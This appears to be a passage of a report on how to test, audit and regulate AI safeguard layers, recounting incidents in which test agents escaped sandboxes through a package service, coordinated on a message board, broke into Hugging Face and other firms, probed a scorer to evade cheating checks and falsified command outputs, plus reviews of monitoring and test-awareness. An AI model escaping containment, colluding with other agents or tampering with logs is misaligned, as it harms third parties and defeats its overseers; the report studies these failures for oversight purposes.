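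The activity began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not raise an alert until 28 July, because nobody had set up monitoring to watch the exercise as it ran. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The figure of 10 in 122 needs careful interpretation because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

### Public databases and confidential reports

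Public databases contain much less about individual layers. The AI Incident Database groups news articles and company statements about the same event. Its entry *Incident 1604* covers a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The entry describes the incident, gives a timeline, and lists the systems involved and the companies that allegedly developed them, deployed them or suffered harm.

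The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports and classifies them automatically. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records the type of harm, the industry, who was affected and the AI system's task. It lists the task as "Event/anomaly detection", although Anthropic's models were trying to break into computers.

Neither record has a separate field for the safeguard that failed, though their descriptions mention a fault, vulnerable software in OpenAI's case and a misconfigured test environment in Anthropic's. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) similarly attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by Meta's testing partner. None of the three descriptions covers what the testers' own monitoring did. Three records are too few to show how often these databases identify the failed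 safeguard, but a random sample of a few hundred would be enough for an estimate.

The OECD also published a common reporting framework in February 2025. Its 29 criteria are meant to help countries describe incidents in the same way, so that policymakers can compare harms and identify risky systems. A bank using it would still want to attach a table of its own safeguard layers.

Counts based on press reports cannot give a failure rate. The expected number of reported incidents is

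$$I=N f q,$$

where $N$ is the number of uses, $f$ is the share of uses that fail, and $q$ is the share of failures that reach the press. Suppose a database has 20 incidents one year and 80 the next. If use of AI doubled and journalists found out about twice as large a share of the failures, the failure rate did not change at all. The count also depends on what someone calls one incident. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the Hugging Face break-in, which involved about 700 agents.

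In the United States, NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the aviation regulator. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The regulator can waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

A similar system for AI could collect facts that no log contains. A clerk might admit to approving payments unread because a manager rewards speed, and another bank could then look for the same problem. Laws that set reporting deadlines are less likely to produce such a report, since they mostly concern serious harm. Staff may also notice a weakness before any incident. A New York Times article in the AI Incident Database's entry reports that two OpenAI employees raised security concerns with executives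 months before the break-in and were ignored. But confidential reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate either, because people choose whether to report.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. They had no direct internet access, but they could get software packages through a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents used this service to reach the internet and to leave messages for each other. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

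The safeguards performed as follows.

| Safeguard | Purpose | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Training and task instructions | Keep agents to the exercise | Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway |
| Misuse classifiers | Block dangerous hacking | Switched off, to measure the models' full ability |
| Production instructions and automatic review of actions | Discourage or hold risky actions | Not in use |
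| Sandbox | Isolate each agent's computer | Two agents gained control of the machines hosting their sandboxes |
| Outbound network controls | Keep agents off the internet | Blocked a direct attempt, but agents got out through the package service |
| Package service | Supply software without open internet access | Gave agents a route out and a message board |
| OpenAI's security monitoring | Alert staff to suspicious activity | Raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
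| OpenAI's responders | Stop dangerous activity | Let the evaluation continue in June, made repairs in early July, and shut it down after the third alert |
| Hugging Face's monitoring | Detect intruders | Flagged the intrusion |

The classifiers and the automatic review were not running, so the incident does not count as a miss for either. Weaknesses in the package service were a common cause of failure for two kinds of isolation. OpenAI relied on the service to separate agents from the internet, and agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other all shared it.

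OpenAI had early warnings. Staff had seen agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service offline, repaired it and let evaluations resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had internet access again.

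Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That seems right for the break-in itself, since OpenAI's account lists no alert between 5 and 19 July. In June, however, the monitoring worked but the response failed, so better detectors alone would not have changed the decision to let the evaluation run.

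Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security signals, had flagged the attack. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

The alert on 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, which helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI learned that its agents were involved about nine days after the intrusion began.

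When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The bank could have the same problem if an investigator sent a forged invoice through B's guard, so it should arrange in advance for investigators to bypass the guard.

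After the intrusion, which had spread over a weekend, Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week. OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment that the agents had used, began requiring stronger sandboxes for risky work, and expanded monitoring of its models' reasoning. It now also expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the June evaluation.

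OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But a test against a single known attack does not show how often the monitoring would miss other attacks or how many false alarms staff would have to handle.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

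Wijk and colleagues also corrected the explanation of why it happened. In a later reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating, although OpenAI had not switched on such a check. Hiding the solutions better would therefore have done little to remove the agents' motive.

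Removing impossible tasks might do more. OpenAI reports that the 898 exercises included 198 that no model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's response, so most of the table above depends on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions they describe, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

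The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model involved in the attack. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, to analyse it. They warn that it made mistakes and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that, while drafting and editing, they were aware that they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

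Even the transcripts were not entirely reliable. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified the results of some commands, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, but it may be referring to different logs. The investigators published their report before seeing OpenAI's, so they could not address the difference.

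A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. METR has called for AI companies to systematically log misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the worst cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers lead those investigations, or at least review them.

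### Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The tests used an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out.

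The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed either. Live monitoring of the tests, or a check of the connections beforehand, could have caught the problem sooner. One model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but an older one carried on after recognising a real system. Anthropic says it is now expanding its monitoring and checking its vendors more rigorously.

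Anthropic found the incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. This rate is more informative than a list of incidents, but it is not the failure rate within the faulty environment. If only 600 of the runs had used that environment, for example, its failure rate would have been 1%.

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Irregular had notified Meta of the breach. Irregular described the cause as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies a block on internet access as the safeguard that failed, but does not name the company that Meta's model attacked. Without a count of Meta's test runs, outsiders cannot compare its failure rate with Anthropic's.

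Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google's Gemini had a similar problem, hacking three companies in May during a test run by Irregular. Counting incidents by developer would show separate failures at Anthropic, Meta and Google, but all three developers depended on the same tester. The bank would share a common cause of failure with other banks if B sold the same guard to every bank in the country.

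These cases show that the layers involved can fail, but not how often they do. If a layer misses one of 1,000 harmful cases, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%, so the upper end is about 200 times the lower. Even this interval assumes that someone counted all 1,000 cases and didn't choose the layer because it had failed.

An incident can still become a test for other companies, as OpenAI's did for Anthropic. If a forged invoice gets past B's guard at another bank, B could remove the customer's details and send the invoice to everyone who uses the guard. Each bank could then run it through its own assistant the same day and record which layer, if any, stops it.

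## Having outsiders check the evidence

The bank now has test results, logs and incident records, but everyone who produced them wants the layers to look good. Vendor B wants to keep its contract, and the bank's managers chose B. An outside auditor can check their evidence. However, audits differ widely in what they examine, and a guard model that misses half of all frauds could pass some audits.

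### An audit of vendor B's guard

Suppose the bank asks an auditor to check B's guard. "The guard works" is too vague to audit, so they first agree on a claim that evidence could contradict. They use the claim in the bank's test record that guard 4.2, at a threshold of 0.80, misses fewer than 1% of forged invoices. They also agree on the period to examine and on what result would count as a failure, because the bank could always pass if it set the pass mark after seeing the results.

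This claim leaves out account takeover, so even a perfect result would cover only some of the bank's frauds. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. She also says an assessor's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls. Both warnings are sensible, though her firm, Schellman, sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out.

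The auditor also needs access. The bank can open its own ledger, logs and complaints to the auditor, but B must separately agree to release verdicts and accept test cases, because the bank's contract with the auditor does not bind B. Documents alone won't be enough. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors with a million documents get no more done than auditors with none, and that they mainly need access to people. Clerk 12, for example, could probably explain in a minute why an approval takes nine seconds. Chiodo also wants the audit team to have the same roles as the development team. For the bank, that means someone who knows payment fraud, someone who can test a guard model and someone who understands integrator C's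 software.

The auditor should choose which records to examine and take them from the payment ledger, since gaps in coverage won't show up in B's log. If the auditor picks 60 payments at random and finds a verdict for each, the guard probably covers at least 95% of payments.

The auditor uses the incident records to check whether the verdicts were right. They list 300 known frauds over 30 days, of which the guard missed 30, or 10%. The claimed miss rate of below 1% excludes account takeovers, which the 300 may include, so the 10% figure may not contradict it. But suppose 200 of the frauds were forged invoices and the guard missed 12 of them. Its miss rate on forged invoices would then be 6%, which casts doubt on the claim.

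The auditor then reruns 30 of the bank's original 300 test invoices. Matching verdicts would show that the bank recorded its results correctly. The invoices may still have been too easy, so the auditor also writes 100 new ones modelled on recent frauds. If the guard misses six of these, the 95% range for its miss rate is about 2% to 13%. A guard with a true miss rate of 1% would miss six or more less than one time in a thousand.

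Like the bank's own planted cases, these invoices should arrive through ordinary customer accounts, in case A's model recognises a test. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning doesn't.

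In the report, the auditor should put the 6% beside the bank's "below 1%", name the version tested, and list what the audit left out and what any company refused to provide. After B repairs the guard, the auditor tests it again on new invoices, since B may have trained it on the first 100. Outside reviews don't always include this retest. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research reported flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

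### What certificates and reports cover

B may already have a certificate and offer it in place of such an audit. Whether it helps depends on the kind.

| Kind of check | What the assessor examines | Does it test whether a layer catches failures? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How a company manages its AI: policies, duties, risk assessments, corrections | No |
| SOC 2 type I report | Whether a service company has designed suitable controls, at one date | No |
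| SOC 2 type II report | Whether those controls also operated over a period, often several months or a year | Only if the company includes a catch rate in its description of the control |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent's safeguards, with technical tests that the assessor repeats every quarter | Yes, for the failures in the tests |
| Expert review of a risk argument | Whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion | Only if the reviewers run their own tests |

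ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. B could meet it with a poor guard, as long as it measured the guard's performance, assigned someone to improve it and kept records of the work. Certification would still be of some use to the bank, because a company without any such process is unlikely to notice when its guard gets worse.

Accountants write SOC 2 reports after examining a company's controls over security and related matters. The type II report covers operating effectiveness, which to an auditor means only that a control worked as described throughout a period. If the bank describes its control as "a clerk approves every payment above £500", the auditor might draw 25 such payments and check whether each was approved. The roofer's forged invoice would count as a success, because clerk 12 did approve it.

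The bank can get more from the same audit by describing the control differently. It might write that it plants 100 frauds in the clerks' queue every quarter, that clerks reject at least 80, and that a manager investigates any shortfall. The auditor would then have to look at the rejection rate.

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what the bank wants to know. Desai reports that the American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification. The bank should still ask which attacks the testers used, since an agent that resists requests for malware may still pay a forged invoice. Retesting is quarterly, so if B updates its guard every month, two versions in three will reach the bank without a retest.

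### Agreeing with a conclusion and rejecting the evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public examples of the last kind of check, though they concern catastrophes rather than payment fraud. Anthropic argues in each report that the risk from its models is low, and METR examines the argument. The first review, a pilot, was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts.

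In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic gave METR five passages removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. The model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught, and suspected there was more.

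METR said its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. This is reasonable evidence about the model's abilities, because many people were trying it on many tasks, but weaker evidence about rare disasters. If a model caused one major incident a year on average, a five-week period would still pass without one about 91% of the time.

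The May review was harsher. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used Opus 4.6 to argue that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, too few answer options and poorly worded questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The bank would make the same mistake if it treated a request as cleared when B's guard had given no answer.

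METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR published two reviews, one of the original and one that took the planned changes into account. METR recommends reading the first. Publishing a review of the original report is a good rule for any auditor, because otherwise a company could improve its evidence after seeing a draft review and hide that it had made its decision on worse evidence.

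METR published its review of Anthropic's next report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was again that the risk had been low, as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

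A low overall risk therefore does not necessarily mean that any safeguard layer works. If few criminals had discovered the bank's assistant yet, the bank's losses would be small even with the guard switched off. An auditor could accurately report that losses were small, but the bank could not tell from that alone whether its guard worked.

By November METR had far more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the companion study, for which METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier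 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind those figures. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

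### Four companies and their terms

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

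The companies could not veto the published report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could withdraw at any time before approving the use of their non-public information, and METR would not reveal that they had withdrawn. They could also redact or anonymise that information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

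METR is unusually frank about how the need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It challenged redactions only when they seemed important, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a bank choosing between two developers would have wanted those comparisons.

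The terms have varied a lot within a single year.

| Review | What METR could examine | What companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| METR, four companies, early 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | Redact their own information or leave silently, but not veto the report |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact the review; Anthropic did neither |
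| METR, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose this |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out new terms for these evaluators in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, evaluators in the lowest of three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR, in the top tier, has similar publishing rights, and six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

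Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Under those terms, an auditor could not check the bank's guard, because the frauds are in the customer data. The bank would have to remove names and account details before sharing the data, or let the auditor read the invoices on its premises.

### Who pays, and who decides whether to invite them back

An evaluator who depends on a company for money or access has a reason to be lenient with it. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed the state's new evaluator laws, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

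Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Shopping works even if every assessor is honest. If three auditors examine B's guard, and each independently has a 30% chance of reaching a favourable verdict, B has about a 66% chance of getting at least one favourable report. It can then show the bank that report and withhold the others. A company has a similar advantage if it can quit a review without disclosing it. The bank should therefore ask B for a list of every assessment it has commissioned, including unfinished ones.

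Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. This would remove the fee as a source of pressure, but METR's experience suggests that some pressure would remain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no pay for its evaluations. It still needs companies to give it access, and it uses the free computing credits they provide for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A pooled fund would solve the whole problem only if someone other than the company also chose the evaluator and guaranteed access.

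More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as in-house safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. Editorial control is essential because it lets every group publish, so readers can compare their findings. If the company decided which groups could publish, admitting more of them would give it more reports from which to choose favorable ones.

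*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and too many personal ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

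Working inside the company could strengthen those ties. Chiodo wants auditors to have access to people but worries that they will go to Friday drinks with the staff and find it hard to criticise friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards, whom Krywko also quotes, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would help, as would having colleagues who have never worked at the company review the final report.

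Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from security companies, which sell testing and advice. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a leading AI developer, and that what auditors don't reach is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement the best news he has seen all week. Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but even a small random sample of records would support a conclusion about all the records, with a known margin of error. If the six read whatever they reached first, their findings would apply only to what they read.

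METR's record offers some evidence against the charge that it can't criticise Anthropic. It called the company's evidence inadequate in May and October, and in November it doubted the company's position on its own warning threshold. But readers can't tell from published criticism how much an evaluator left out, and METR has acknowledged leaving some out of its report on the four companies.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

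Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach of trust'* (2026), Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him, verbally and without details, was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he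 had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes a company statement that a thorough investigation found all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The statement describes a significant breach of trust that went beyond what their public letter covered. OpenAI also says it remains committed to outside assessment and was finalising contracts with assessors. It gave no details of the breach because it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

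The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell what is safe to say. Before an audit begins, the bank and its vendors could give staff written rules about what they may tell the auditor and promise not to punish anyone who follows them. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. In a private interview, clerk 12 could talk without a manager present about that manager's pressure to work faster.

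### Compulsory and voluntary audits

A law could require companies to admit auditors, but companies might then do as little as the law allows. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argues that this makes it harder for assessors to win the cooperation they need for deeper changes. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

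Bauer-Kahan sees the opposite danger in voluntary audits, which a company may commission to reassure the public without sincerely looking for problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. In the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest.

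The New York example is evidence against narrow requirements more than against compulsory audits in general. If a law only required the bank to have its guard audited every year, the bank could buy a SOC 2 type I report and never test the guard on a single fraud. A law that required the auditor to write new frauds, run them through the whole assistant and publish the share that got paid would be much harder to satisfy with paperwork. Even a bank doing the minimum would then have to learn its residual failure rate for those frauds.

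## What laws and voluntary agreements accept as proof

None of the main AI laws and agreements of 2026 requires that test. Most of them apply to developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, and concern catastrophes such as biological attacks. Developer A may have to follow several of them, but they mostly don't cover vendor B, integrator C or the bank. The bank still has a reason to read them, because what A publishes to comply may be the only evidence about A's safeguards that the bank can get without negotiating.

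The rules already in force include many exact numbers, such as deadlines for reporting incidents and maximum fines, but none gives a number for how often a safeguard may fail.

| Instrument | Must safeguards be shown to work, or only described? | By what measure? | Who checks? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary, September 2026) | Shown | "Operating as intended" | An internal team and an outside auditor | None |
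| Paris Call (voluntary, November 2026) | Tested "where appropriate" | No common limit | Outside testers | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Shown | Metrics and thresholds the provider sets beforehand | Usually the provider itself | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, most capable general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | Shown | Risk limits the developer sets | The developer, usually an outside evaluator, and the EU's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
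| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Described, and the developer must do what it described | The developer's own framework | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California, evaluator laws (signed September 2026) | Neither, since they regulate evaluators | Not yet settled | Evaluators that meet state standards | No general duty to hire one |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Described, and the developer must do what it described | The developer's own framework | A state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
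| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Described, then audited | Compliance | An independent auditor, every year | State enforcement |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Assessed | No binding federal standard | Licensed private organisations | Civil or criminal penalties, in the July version |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Shown before release | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | Private organisations, then the regulator | No release without approval |
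| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Shown before use | Standards the government would set | Government evaluators inside the company | Civil penalties, blocked release |
| Amodei's outline (proposal) | Shown | Risk assessments and tests | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | Government could block training |
| Hassabis's standards body (proposal) | Shown before release | Tests the body would design | The body | Depends on the powers it gets |
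| OpenAI's blueprint (proposal) | Shown before release | Standards a federal centre would develop | The centre and a yearly auditor | Penalties for breaking the rules, but no power to block release |

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. The controls are meant to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep models from breaking into other systems. Under the accord, an internal team makes sure that the controls are "operating as intended" and that problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses this, and an independent committee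 of the board receives reports from both.

A description of the controls isn't enough under the accord, because somebody has to check them. But each company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose company A has a monitor that watches for agents trying to leave a test environment. The accord's wording would allow A to intend that the monitor run during every test, which a checker could confirm from a log, or that it catch 95% of planted escape attempts, which the checker would need an experiment to confirm.

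Desai noted gaps in who may act as an auditor, and National Law Review also finds that the approach includes no test methods, no duty to publish the results and no penalty. It still considers the approach promising, because a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay relevant longer than a rule about how to build a model. It also notes that a company may have strong financial reasons to release a model despite unresolved risks, so it helps if the directors see the auditor's findings.

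In MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), however, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objects that companies can "define what counts as safety". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The accord was still a change of position. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials had previously distrusted the main outside evaluators because of the evaluators' ideological leanings.

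CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed in December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee review compliance by then. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check.

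The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is even looser. The Next Web reported that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but that the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

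### Europe

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a measured result. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they define beforehand. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. If these rules applied to B's guard, B would have to choose a maximum miss rate, test the guard against it and tell the bank how accurate the guard was.

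The EU AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't apply to systems that detect financial fraud, because the Act's entry for credit scoring exempts them. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, most providers of listed systems will assess their own compliance.

Developer A may have duties sooner. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks they find. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

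A can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter requires A to define levels of risk in advance, explain which levels it considers acceptable and leave a margin for error. Its safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks well enough to keep the risk acceptable. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or A has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A sends the results to the Commission's AI Office.

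A still chooses the limits. It might accept safeguards that take experts 40 hours to get past, while a rival accepts 10 hours. But A must justify its choice to an office that can demand more information, test the model itself and impose a fine. On paper, that makes Europe's check on frontier developers the strongest in force. The bank will learn little from it about forged invoices, because the four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

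### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, judges whether its safeguards work, and uses outside assessors. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about risk.

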